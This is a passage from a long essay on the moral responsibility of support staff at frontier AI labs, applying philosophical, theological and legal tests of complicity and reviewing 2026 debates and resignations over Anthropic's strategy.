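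If each refusal removes a third of a job, ten refusals remove about three. A group has more effect than its members would separately only if something changes as more people refuse, such as the lab running out of replacements.

Suppose a lab needs 50 cluster engineers, and 200 qualified people would accept the job. The first 150 refusals leave no post empty, though the lab has to take weaker candidates. Every refusal after that creates a vacancy. If an engineer thinks there is a 4% chance that at least 150 others will refuse, his own refusal leaves an average of 0.04 posts empty, in addition to any loss in the quality of the lab's hires. He can't know in advance whether that many others will refuse, so a public pledge could help by showing how many had signed.

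The lab would respond by raising pay, training people or automating the work. Paying 50 engineers an extra $50,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million, which on the earlier estimates would delay the lab's progress by about 20 minutes. Leaving the posts empty would delay it far more. The plan would not work among payroll managers, because millions of people can run a payroll and a lab could pay an outside firm to do it.

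People who already work at a lab have more power than applicants, because the lab would have to replace them all at once and would lose what they know. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in autumn 2023, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Their threat was strong, but they used it to restore their chief executive, not to slow the company down. When senior safety staff resigned the following spring, OpenAI dissolved their team. If only the most worried people leave, a lab may lose more safety work than capabilities work.

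A refusal aimed at one lab also has a limited effect. If the leader is three months ahead, its staff can delay the first AGI by about three months at most, because the runner-up then gets there first. Gan estimates a similar limit for a lab that restrains itself. In the main scenario, all three labs race and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops capabilities research, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same low level, the chance falls to 6%. The percentages rest on illustrative assumptions, but they show that restraint reduces the risk much more when it covers every lab.

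A staff boycott would therefore have to reach every leading lab, including any abroad, to have the same effect as a common rule. That is very hard to organise by persuading individual engineers. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists tried a different approach in 2026, signing a letter that urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. A job refusal that attracts attention could help such a campaign, and might then affect the race more through politics than by leaving a job unfilled.

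## Judging responsibility when your own effect is small

If three labs are evenly matched and a capable runner-up is available, the payroll and office manager brings AGI forward by about 35 seconds for each year she works. She could decide that this effect is too small to make her responsible, or she could feel that she is helping to build something dangerous and that the number of seconds doesn't matter. Philosophers, theologians and judges have proposed several tests for judging people whose help towards a possible wrong was small or easy to replace.

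### George and the keener rival

The best-known case is from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons, but the chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to someone who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster.

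Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for people's happiness. They would tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the research would slow down. Williams disagrees, because this reasoning makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. Williams calls this idea negative responsibility. If George accepted it, he would have to drop his deepest convictions whenever the next person in line was worse. Williams regards that as an attack on George's integrity, because George's actions would no longer come from what he believes in.

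So "someone else would do it" doesn't settle the question, even when it is true. But the case doesn't show that everyone should refuse such a job. George is seriously committed to opposing these weapons, and someone with only mild doubts would have less integrity to lose. Williams also admits that the story leaves out George's other options. Integrity can also matter less than what other people have at stake. In Williams's companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right to tell him to do it.

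George also differs from most support staff because he would do the weapons research himself, while a payroll manager at the same laboratory would only pay him. He is less keen than his rival, so he would slow the research down, which is a reason for him to take the job. A lab usually chooses a reliability engineer because he is better than the runner-up, so he would speed the lab up, which is a reason for him to turn the job down. The safety team's operations manager is in the easiest position. If she would fight harder for her team than whoever would otherwise get the job, her convictions and the consequences both favour taking it.

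Williams calls it bad faith to think that a person's roles could adequately describe their responsibilities. On his view, the payroll manager can't excuse herself by saying "I only do the payroll." That describes her job accurately, but it doesn't settle whether she should be doing it at an AI lab.

### Adding up tiny contributions

Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book shaped the modern debate about small contributions, thought people often miscalculate their own effect. One mistake is to divide the total effect by the number of people involved.

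In one of his examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and the fifth could instead save ten others alone. If all five stand on the platform, each person's share is twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But four would have been enough, so the ten others die unnecessarily. If only four people are available, all hundred lives depend on each of them.

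An Anthropic employee who thinks she bears 1/5,300 of the blame is making this mistake. A payroll manager with an equally good runner-up is like the fifth rescuer, whose presence changes nothing, while an engineer the lab can't replace is more like one of only four rescuers, all of whom are needed.

Another mistake is to treat a very small effect as no effect. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the torturers cause agony. It would be absurd to conclude that none of them does anything wrong.

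In the 1984 book, Parfit gave two possible explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each adds a little to the suffering of many people, or each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to the group and argued that the effects of single acts are always enough to explain the wrong. On this later view, whether the payroll manager acts wrongly depends on the effect she should expect her own decision to have, not on whether she belongs to an organisation that does harm.

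An engineer can't always escape blame by pointing to a replacement. In one of Parfit's examples, two men shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, so neither man made him die any sooner. If neither knew about the other, Parfit still blames both, because each had reason to believe he was killing someone. If they agreed on it beforehand, each is to blame for making the other's shot more likely. Similarly, an engineer who took the job without asking whether anyone else would do it can't later use the runner-up as an excuse. If he also persuaded two friends to join, he has to count their work too.

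Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, shows how to estimate an effect that will probably be zero. A butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Twenty-four purchases out of 25 change nothing, but one causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should therefore reason:

expected harm = chance of triggering the order × harm from the order = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

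The result is the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every chicken sold. Kagan also imagines a light on the counter that turns from green to yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. While the light is green, a customer can buy a chicken without causing harm. A job applicant can sometimes get similar information. If the lab tells her that someone equally good could start on the same day, her position is close to that of a customer who sees a green light.

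The same method shows why 35 seconds might matter. Suppose reaching AGI a year sooner raised the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point, which is an invented figure. Reaching it 35 seconds sooner, about a millionth of a year, would then raise the chance by about one in 90 million. With eight billion people alive, that is about 90 deaths on average. The reliability engineer's 40 minutes would cause about 6,000 deaths on average.

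These figures leave out the lives that an earlier AGI might save, which could outweigh them. If a year's acceleration adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk, the payroll manager's figure falls below one death. But anyone who accepts the larger risk can't dismiss a 35-second acceleration as trivial. Parfit similarly argued that nuclear engineers would be badly wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

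The safety team's operations manager both raises and lowers the risk. On the earlier estimates, before considering a replacement, she speeds up capabilities at her lab by three and a half minutes a year. With a one-in-three chance that the lab gets to AGI first, she brings AGI forward by an expected 70 seconds, which adds about one in 45 million to the chance of catastrophe. If her team has 40 researchers, the time she frees raises its output by about 0.2%. She therefore lowers the risk overall if the team's work reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 90,000 a year.

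### Could such a small effect be no effect at all?

Kagan's method assumes that the customer has no information about where the trigger lies. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this kind of answer. Supply chains contain slack, such as surplus stock that nobody sells, and someone who knows this may have good reason to think that one purchase is much less likely to change anything than the average implies.

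Labs have slack too. If managers have fixed a release for Tuesday, researchers who lose an hour to a payroll error may make it up on Monday evening. The payroll manager's effect would then be close to zero on most days. It could still be large on a rare day when the lost hour makes a team miss its turn on the cluster and wait until the following week. Nobody has published data on how often this happens. The engineer's effect is more plausible, because researchers can immediately use extra computing power on a busy cluster.

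Nefsky raises a different objection in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. A tiny change in something that causes harm may make no difference to the harm. One car journey might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre, for example, without making any flood worse. It is similarly hard to believe that governments would be less ready for AGI because it arrived 35 seconds sooner, unless those seconds fell at a critical moment.

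Nefsky also presents a dilemma for people who judge acts by their expected effects. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies constantly and drives a large car for fun on Sundays. Ms Green lives very simply but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If the expected harm of one drive is too small to outweigh the driver's pleasure, Ms Lavish does nothing wrong, which seems mistaken. If the harm is large enough to make her Sunday drive wrong, then a hiking trip by Ms Green that produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure is wrong too, which also seems mistaken.

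The dilemma applies to jobs as well. Two engineers might each spend a year in the same post, one after ten years at a series of labs for the money and the other before moving into security work elsewhere. The expected effect of that year is the same for both. Nefsky thinks people need what philosophers call an imperfect duty, which requires them to do enough over time but leaves them some choice about how. On that view, a year of support work could be acceptable as part of a career that does enough to reduce the risk.

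Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that an act can also help bring about an outcome without making a difference by itself. Roughly, an act helps if the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. For example, if a cart carrying water to thirsty people might arrive half empty, adding a pint helps, even if nobody would notice the difference.

This separates the three jobs quite well. A shortage of payroll managers at labs is very unlikely to delay AGI, but a shortage of people who can run huge clusters could, so the engineer helps to bring AGI about even if he is replaceable. Safety research could fall short for lack of good support, so the operations manager helps that research succeed.

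### Knowingly joining in

Many people would blame the payroll manager more for taking part than for her effect. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz developed this idea in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the fire would have been about as bad if any one of them had not flown. Kutz holds each of them accountable anyway, because each knowingly did his part in a joint attack.

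Kutz judges responsibility by a person's "participatory intention", meaning their intention to do their part in something a group is doing together. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) summarises Kutz's view as being that a person with this intention is one of those who can say "We did it".

The reliability engineer clearly meets the condition, even if he doesn't want AGI to arrive sooner, because the only reason to restart a training run is to train the model. The payroll manager's case is less clear. She has joined the project if she sees her job as helping to build AGI, but she may have joined only the company's administration if she sees it as paying 5,000 people correctly, though she knows what those people are doing. The operations manager has joined a project to make AI safer, and she also joins the wider project of building AGI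 when her team helps get a model ready for release.

Kutz's test has the advantage that being replaceable doesn't cancel anyone's responsibility. But it depends heavily on how people think about their own work. Two payroll managers could do the same things and be judged differently because one believes in the mission. An employee could also try to avoid responsibility by not thinking about what the company does.

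Nefsky also objects that if adding a pint of water to the cart wouldn't help anyone, it is unclear why a person should think of it as doing their part. Kutz could reply that adding the pint expresses solidarity with the people who need water, but holding up a banner would do that just as well.

This is less of a problem for a job. The lab needs somebody to run payroll, so the work is useful even if the employee doing it is replaceable. It is therefore natural to call the work her part in what the lab does, whether or not she makes a difference.

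Wieland and van Oeveren, whose view Nefsky also discusses, drop the intention requirement. In their account, people participate in causing a harm if they add to whatever causes it, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and enough others do the same. If AI research is the cause, every employee who speeds it up participates, whatever they think about their work, and so does every customer whose payments fund it.

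### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin wanted an answer that allowed for degrees of responsibility. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) draws on the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the people who had organised it controlled the camps and took some of the aid, so relief workers who kept innocent people alive also helped killers to regroup.

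Lepora and Goodin judge the helper's blame by four main things:

- how bad the wrong is
- how freely and knowingly the helper acted
- how much the help contributed, including how central it was and how close to the wrong
- how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose

They multiply the first three together, so someone who contributed nothing, or had no choice, gets no blame for contributing. Sharing the purpose adds to the blame. Help counts as a contribution if the wrong might have depended on it had things gone differently, even if it didn't make the difference in the end.

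The first item is the same for everyone at a lab and is the most disputed. The engineer scores higher than the payroll manager on contribution, because his work is closer to the models and fewer people can do it. They may score the same on knowledge. Someone who takes either job after reading widely about AI risk acts more knowingly than a colleague who has never heard of it. Debts, a sick child or a visa tied to the job make the choice less free.

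An employee who holds shares in the lab gains if it beats its rivals, even if she thinks the race is dangerous. Owning shares doesn't prove that she wants the lab to go faster, but it gives her a financial reason to want that.

Lepora and Goodin also think that a person can be complicit and still do the right thing overall. A relief worker may have been right to stay in the camps because so many people would have died without food and medicine. The operations manager could similarly say that she helps a company whose main work worries her, and accepts some responsibility for that, because her team's research would suffer if she left.

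### The Catholic tests

Catholic theologians have worked on this problem for centuries, often with servants and employees in mind. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant who helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman commits no serious sin if he helps only because he fears something like dismissal. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop, later set out the distinctions that most Catholic writers still use.

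**Formal and material cooperation.** A person who helps a wrongdoer cooperates formally if they share the wrongdoer's intention, and materially if they don't. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation can be acceptable if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and they have a serious enough reason for it.

Theologians distinguish proximate from remote cooperation in a wrong. The closer the help is to the wrong, the better the reason for helping has to be. They also ask for a better reason if the wrong couldn't happen without the help, so replaceability counts here too.

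In December 2020 the Vatican's doctrinal office applied these distinctions to Covid vaccines whose makers had used cell lines from fetuses aborted decades earlier. It judged that a person who took one cooperated only remotely in the abortions, and that taking it was acceptable when no vaccine without that connection was available.

The payroll manager's cooperation is material and remote, unless she took the job because she wants the lab to win the race. Earning a living might be a good enough reason for it. The engineer's cooperation is proximate, because keeping a run going is very close to training the model. He would need a weightier reason, and the servant's case suggests that fear of losing a job isn't always weighty enough. The operations manager has a good purpose, and her help to the rest of the lab is mostly remote. But Catholic writers also ask whether cooperation makes a wrong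 look respectable, and it is fair to ask that about a safety team.

| Test | Payroll and office manager | Cluster reliability engineer | Safety team's operations manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on risk | Very small, perhaps zero | Larger | May lower the risk |
| Helping without making a difference | Barely helps AGI arrive sooner | Helps AGI arrive sooner | Mostly helps safety research |
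| Knowingly joining in | Partly | Yes | Mainly joins the safety work |
| Degree of complicity | Low | Higher | Low to middling, perhaps justified |
| Catholic distinctions | Material, remote | Material, proximate | Material, mostly remote |

All five tests put the engineer closer to the possible wrong than the payroll manager. Their results vary more for the manager than for the engineer, because she contributes so little that her result depends heavily on whether a test measures effects or participation.

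### Two decisions of the US Supreme Court

American courts have faced a similar question about when ordinary help to an organisation makes the helper responsible for what the organisation does. The two best-known recent cases concern terrorism. Only the legal tests are comparable, because working at an AI lab is lawful and any harm from it is a disputed risk.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack by letting the group use their platforms to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and the family had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack. The justices compared the platforms to mobile phones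 and email, which criminals also use.

The Court held that someone who gives little or very general help must have more clearly intended to assist the wrong to be liable for it. The family had also accused Google of sharing advertising revenue with the group, but had not said how much. The Court noted that it might have been as little as $50.

Like Twitter, the payroll manager offers a general service, one that any company needs, but she works full time for one company and knows what it makes, while Twitter had a distant relationship with one group among hundreds of millions of users. An older decision that the Court discussed at length, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), is less favorable to her. A woman had kept the accounts and typed letters for the man she lived with, who made his living from burglary. During one burglary he killed a doctor. She wasn't there and didn't plan it, but a federal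 appeals court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped run the business for years.

Her long and close involvement mattered even though she only did office work. It also mattered that the business was entirely criminal, so there was no legitimate part of it she could have been supporting. A lab's payroll manager also has a long and close involvement, but the lab is not an entirely criminal business.

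The US Supreme Court took a stricter line in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American law bans material support for foreign organisations that the government has listed as terrorist. Activists wanted to teach members of one listed group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Court held by six votes to three that the government could forbid even this. Helpers can break the law if they know what the organisation is, even if they don't want to further its violence.

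One reason was that benign help can free an organisation's other resources for violence, and another was that it can make the organisation look more legitimate. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, replied that lessons in peaceful advocacy are not interchangeable with money or weapons. At an AI lab, whether help in one area frees resources for another depends on how managers set budgets, as discussed earlier. The argument about legitimacy applies most naturally to the safety team. If the team's reputation makes customers and regulators trust the company more, the team's operations manager helps the lab in a way that an estimate of research hours would not include.

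The two decisions are compatible because the Court was answering different questions. *Taamneh* was about who was liable for one attack. *Holder* was about a ban Congress had already placed on helping listed organisations, and the Court deferred heavily to the government's view that such groups are too dangerous to support in any way. No government has made a comparable finding about a frontier lab. Someone who applies *Holder*'s strict rule to a lab's payroll manager has already assumed that the whole company is doing wrong.

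### Does responsibility spread too far?

If the payroll manager is responsible, then the caterer who feeds the researchers, the cloud company that rents out the chips, the customers and perhaps even taxpayers seem responsible too. Critics take this as a sign that the tests are flawed.

The problem is most serious for expected effects. Take a customer who pays a lab $20 a month, or $240 a year. On the same assumptions as the salesperson's $5 million, that revenue speeds up the lab by about a ninth of a second, and brings AGI forward by a third of that on average if the lab has a one-in-three chance of getting there first. If bringing AGI forward by a year adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, each year of the subscription would cause a tenth of a death on average, or one death for every ten customers.

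Few people believe that, even among those who worry about AI. Anyone who finds it absurd has to doubt either the one percentage point figure or the method. This is the strict side of Nefsky's dilemma, and it applies to the 90 deaths attributed to the payroll manager as well as the tenth of a death attributed to the customer. The payroll manager can't consistently use the calculation to condemn her own job but ignore it when she buys a subscription.

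The other tests distinguish better between these people:

- Taxpayers whose government buys AI services have almost no choice in the matter, so Lepora and Goodin's account gives them little or no blame.
- A caterer is easy to replace and does nothing that is specific to AI. Cooking lunch for a lab is material and very remote cooperation.
- Customers don't do a part of the lab's work, so they probably escape under Kutz's test. Katz agrees that it is hard to see a purchase as joining a group's action, but argues that it still contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing, even when it makes no difference. A customer could then be complicit to a small degree.
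- A cloud company that builds a data centre for a lab's training runs is both close and important to them, and may be hard to replace.

Holding the cloud company responsible isn't absurd. Anyone who thinks the reliability engineer shares responsibility for training a dangerous model should probably think the same of the people who supplied the machines. The objection is strong against a test that treats all these people alike, but much weaker against one that allows degrees of responsibility.

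The payroll manager comes somewhere between the caterer and the engineer. Her skills are as general as the caterer's, but she works for the lab every day, follows its instructions and may own shares in it. A caterer who did all her business with one lab would be in much the same position.

### Risk, harm and luck

Most theories of complicity start from a wrong that somebody has done or is about to do. No one has yet died because a lab built AGI, and perhaps no one ever will, so it isn't obvious how these theories apply to the danger from AGI.

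People hold each other responsible for risks. Shrader-Frechette (1987) wrote *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic gas leak at Bhopal, which may have slightly harmed many people who never noticed. She agrees with Parfit that such effects matter, but argues that risk assessment deals with them better. A regulator can forbid a factory to raise everyone's chance of cancer without identifying who will get it.

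Parfit thinks blame doesn't depend on how things turn out. In one of his examples, a parent remembers leaving a baby in the bath and runs upstairs, naturally thinking, "I don't yet know how badly I have acted." Parfit thinks this is a mistake, because the parent was equally careless whether or not the baby is safe. On this view, the engineer doesn't have to wait for AGI to find out whether he acted wrongly, because that depends on whether taking the job was reckless, however AGI turns out.

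The right choice under uncertainty can be one that is certain not to have the best outcome. Parfit describes ten miners trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, and rescuers who can't tell which. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, though they would choose differently if they knew where the miners were. Someone who turns down a lab job because of the risk may likewise have decided well even if AGI turns out to be safe.

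But creating a risk isn't always wrong. People drive cars and build chemical plants, and others accept this if the benefits are large enough and the precautions good enough. A lab could create some danger without wronging anyone, or act wrongly by ignoring its own warnings even if nothing bad happened. The payroll manager's responsibility therefore depends on how her employer behaves as well as on how dangerous AGI is. The risk also falls on people who never agreed to it and may get little of the benefit, which makes it harder to justify than a risk that staff accept for themselves.

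### Blame when people disagree

Well-informed people disagree about the danger. Parfit separates what would be right if someone knew all the facts from what is right given what they have reason to believe, and he says blame depends on the second. An engineer who carefully examines the evidence and reasonably concludes that faster progress is safe may be making a terrible mistake without deserving blame. Parfit doesn't excuse people whose beliefs are unreasonable.

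This makes a payroll manager who has read about AI risk and worries about it seem more open to blame than a colleague who has never thought about it. If blame depended only on what people knew, employees would do better not to find out. Lepora and Goodin avoid this problem by also counting what a person should have known. The chief executives of several labs have publicly called for a slower pace, so anyone working there now would find it hard to say they had no reason to ask about the risk.

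The worried payroll manager can treat her colleagues' optimism as evidence, but she can't use it as an excuse, because she doesn't share it. If people whose judgement she respects have considered the same arguments and think the danger is small, she may have reason to lower her own estimate. She should be more careful with the views of people whose salaries and shares depend on being optimistic, including her own views if she takes the job.

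## Judging whether the company's success is good or bad

The worried payroll manager can't rely on her colleagues' optimism, so she has to judge for herself whether the company's success is good or bad for the world. That judgement matters more in her job than in a researcher's, because a researcher can choose a project, while paying salaries on time helps every project the company has.

In a footnote to his essay about leaving for Anthropic, Carlsmith gives a general rule. As a first approximation, new employees should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so if it does harm overall, they probably do too. But someone's particular work can push in a good direction hard enough to outweigh that. As a formula:

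effect of a job = (how much it strengthens the company × effect of a stronger company) + effect of targeted work

The payroll manager's work has a small effect on the risk of a catastrophe, and the cluster reliability engineer's work has a larger one. Both raise the risk if a stronger lab makes a catastrophe more likely, and lower it if a stronger lab makes one less likely.

The safety team's operations manager also supports work aimed specifically at reducing risk. If her team's research reduces the risk by enough, she does more good than harm even at a harmful company.

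A support worker needs to know whether the world is better off if the company is slightly stronger. That may have a different answer from the more common question of whether the world is better off with the company in it. Suppose Anthropic's example persuades other labs to adopt safety rules, and Anthropic would have just as much influence if it were a week further behind. Its existence could then do good even though each extra day of progress does harm.

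### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build powerful AI responsibly, and Amodei says this works far better when the company is at the frontier than when it is behind. He made the argument in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and discusses the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

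As evidence, Amodei lists choices that made the world safer but lost Anthropic money or goodwill. The company backed SB 53, a California safety law for frontier developers, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees about these losses but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of the choices.

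Carlsmith reached a similar view in November 2025, just before he joined. He judged Anthropic "net positive in expectation" because frontier labs are better placed than others to study the most capable models for faults, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour, warn governments with some authority and support the right regulation. He thought that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He also felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

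He also saw weaknesses in that thought experiment, which requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Many of them might be doing safety work elsewhere. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. Three months after he published the essay, the company dropped its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't keep its models safe.

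Carlsmith doesn't think the verdict on Anthropic has to decide whether someone should work there. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and believes they are right to do it. This is a good argument for Carlsmith, who joined to help design Claude's character, and for the safety team's operations manager. It doesn't help the payroll manager, whose work isn't targeted in this way. Her case rests on his judgement of Anthropic itself, which he said he was less sure of than he would like.

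### The case against helping any lab

Some people who want a halt to frontier AI flatly tell software engineers who ask that they shouldn't work at a lab. They argue that a lab's main product is research that makes AI more capable, and that no lab has a workable way to align an AI smarter than people. In their view, most safety research at the labs either improves the next model or gives the company an excuse to carry on. They would therefore judge a lab by whether it would notice that its plan was failing and stop, rather than by how its plan compares with other labs' plans, and they think every major lab fails that test.

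They also doubt that someone can join a lab and steer it from inside. A new employee would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, and then push the company to act against its financial interests. Many safety-minded people tried this at OpenAI and left.

This position is harder to answer for support roles than for research. A safety researcher can reply that her own project is good, but a payroll manager supports all the projects, and the lab decides how much each one gets. If safety work typically gets 6% of research compute, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, then helping the whole programme breaks even only if each unit of safety research does about sixteen times as much good as each unit of other research does harm (94/6). That is possible, and the calculation leaves out any good the company does by influencing laws and other labs. But if someone takes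 the job for the sake of Anthropic's safety research, her reason applies to only a small part of the work she supports.

Carlsmith agrees with part of the case for a halt. He thinks that in a wiser, better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence yet. But he thinks someone also needs to learn how to make these systems safe, since a halt would be meant to give people time to do that. He adds that labs can help bring about restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors would carry on anyway.

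Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts some of this reasoning but thinks it requires more of a lab. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build something so dangerous because you would do it more safely than your rivals. But he is confident that anyone who does this must also do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, an applicant should ask both how carefully a lab develops AI and how hard it is working to end the race.

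### Is faster AI worth the risk?

People who want AI sooner can make their own estimate. About 60 million people die every year. If AGI prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, and the payroll manager whose work brought AGI forward would help prevent some of them.

Extinction would be so great a loss that even a small reduction in its risk could justify delaying AGI. With eight billion people alive, six million deaths are equivalent to a 0.075 percentage point chance that everyone dies. On these figures, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. Even if AGI prevented every death from the day it arrived, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points. Counting people not yet born would lower the threshold, while counting greater wealth and better health among the living would raise it.

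The argument for speed is therefore strongest for someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny, or that delay would hardly reduce it. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it should prefer a year's delay. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger of building superintelligence. He thinks this is probably true even for selfish people, who would live to enjoy more of the benefits if the world took a few extra years to make the technology safe.

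If faster progress toward AGI is good in itself, the choice of employer matters less. An accountant would do good at any lab, though she would do the most good where her work speeds up progress the most.

### When nobody can tell whether a lab helps or harms

The last position is that nobody knows enough to say. Carlsmith mentions that most actions in AI have this problem. For example, a lab's warning about powerful AI may persuade governments to regulate it and investors to fund it.

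Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that a stronger lab lowers the risk and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The two possibilities mostly cancel out, so the expected benefit of his job is only a fifth of what it would be if he were certain that a stronger lab lowers the risk. If he thought the two were equally likely, the expected benefit would be zero, and he could reasonably choose a job on other grounds.

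But the two amounts may not be equal. If a harmful lab would raise the risk by three times as much as a good one would lower it, the engineer should expect to do harm even though he is 60% confident that the lab is good:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Someone who thinks the company's success could be good or bad still has to ask how bad the bad outcome would be. The tests of complicity also still apply when the effect is uncertain.

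### Three people who left, and colleagues who stayed

In late 2026 three former employees explained publicly why they had left Anthropic. They had done different kinds of work there.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American labs could agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models.

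In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes all frontier companies to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. Benton wrote that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped, because less conscientious people take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. George faced a similar choice at the weapons laboratory. Benton left to join METR, the independent evaluator, believing that governments won't find the will to restrain AI while the public can't see what the labs are doing.

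Shaya Zarkesh's job was the closest to a support role. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, which contributes to the models in roughly the same way as the cluster reliability engineer. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and revised on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) says he quit about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

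Zarkesh thinks the company sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the output of stronger ones (a technique called distillation). He also believes the company's hostile view of its competitors and of China made cooperation harder.

Zarkesh traces much of this to the belief that Anthropic must lead because others can't be trusted to. If employees came to think better of OpenAI, they would find it harder to justify racing against it, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals. He says he didn't see how much this had shaped his own thinking until he left. Another problem with the argument is that people at several labs could each believe theirs is the only responsible one, and all of them would then race even though most were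 wrong.

His letter gives no estimate of how much sooner AGI will arrive because of Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports his claim that it pushed the frontier forward. Anthropic's effect on OpenAI and Google is harder to establish, since both had strong commercial reasons to move fast anyway. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

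Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior colleagues who stayed supported much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that AI companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

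The people who left and the people who stayed mostly agree about the danger. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the resignations alone, since unhappy employees are more likely to leave and to write about it. They disagree about whether to stay. Hubinger and Marks stayed, but both do targeted safety work, and Carlsmith names Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seems right whether or not the company does good overall. Their decision shows that they think their own work there is worth doing, but it gives a payroll manager little evidence about whether the company deserves general help.

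In its official response to Coxon, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. A spokesperson told City AM that the company wanted a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to jointly pace the release of powerful models. On television, Amodei suggested that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that almost immediately, according to So8res.

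### The November statement

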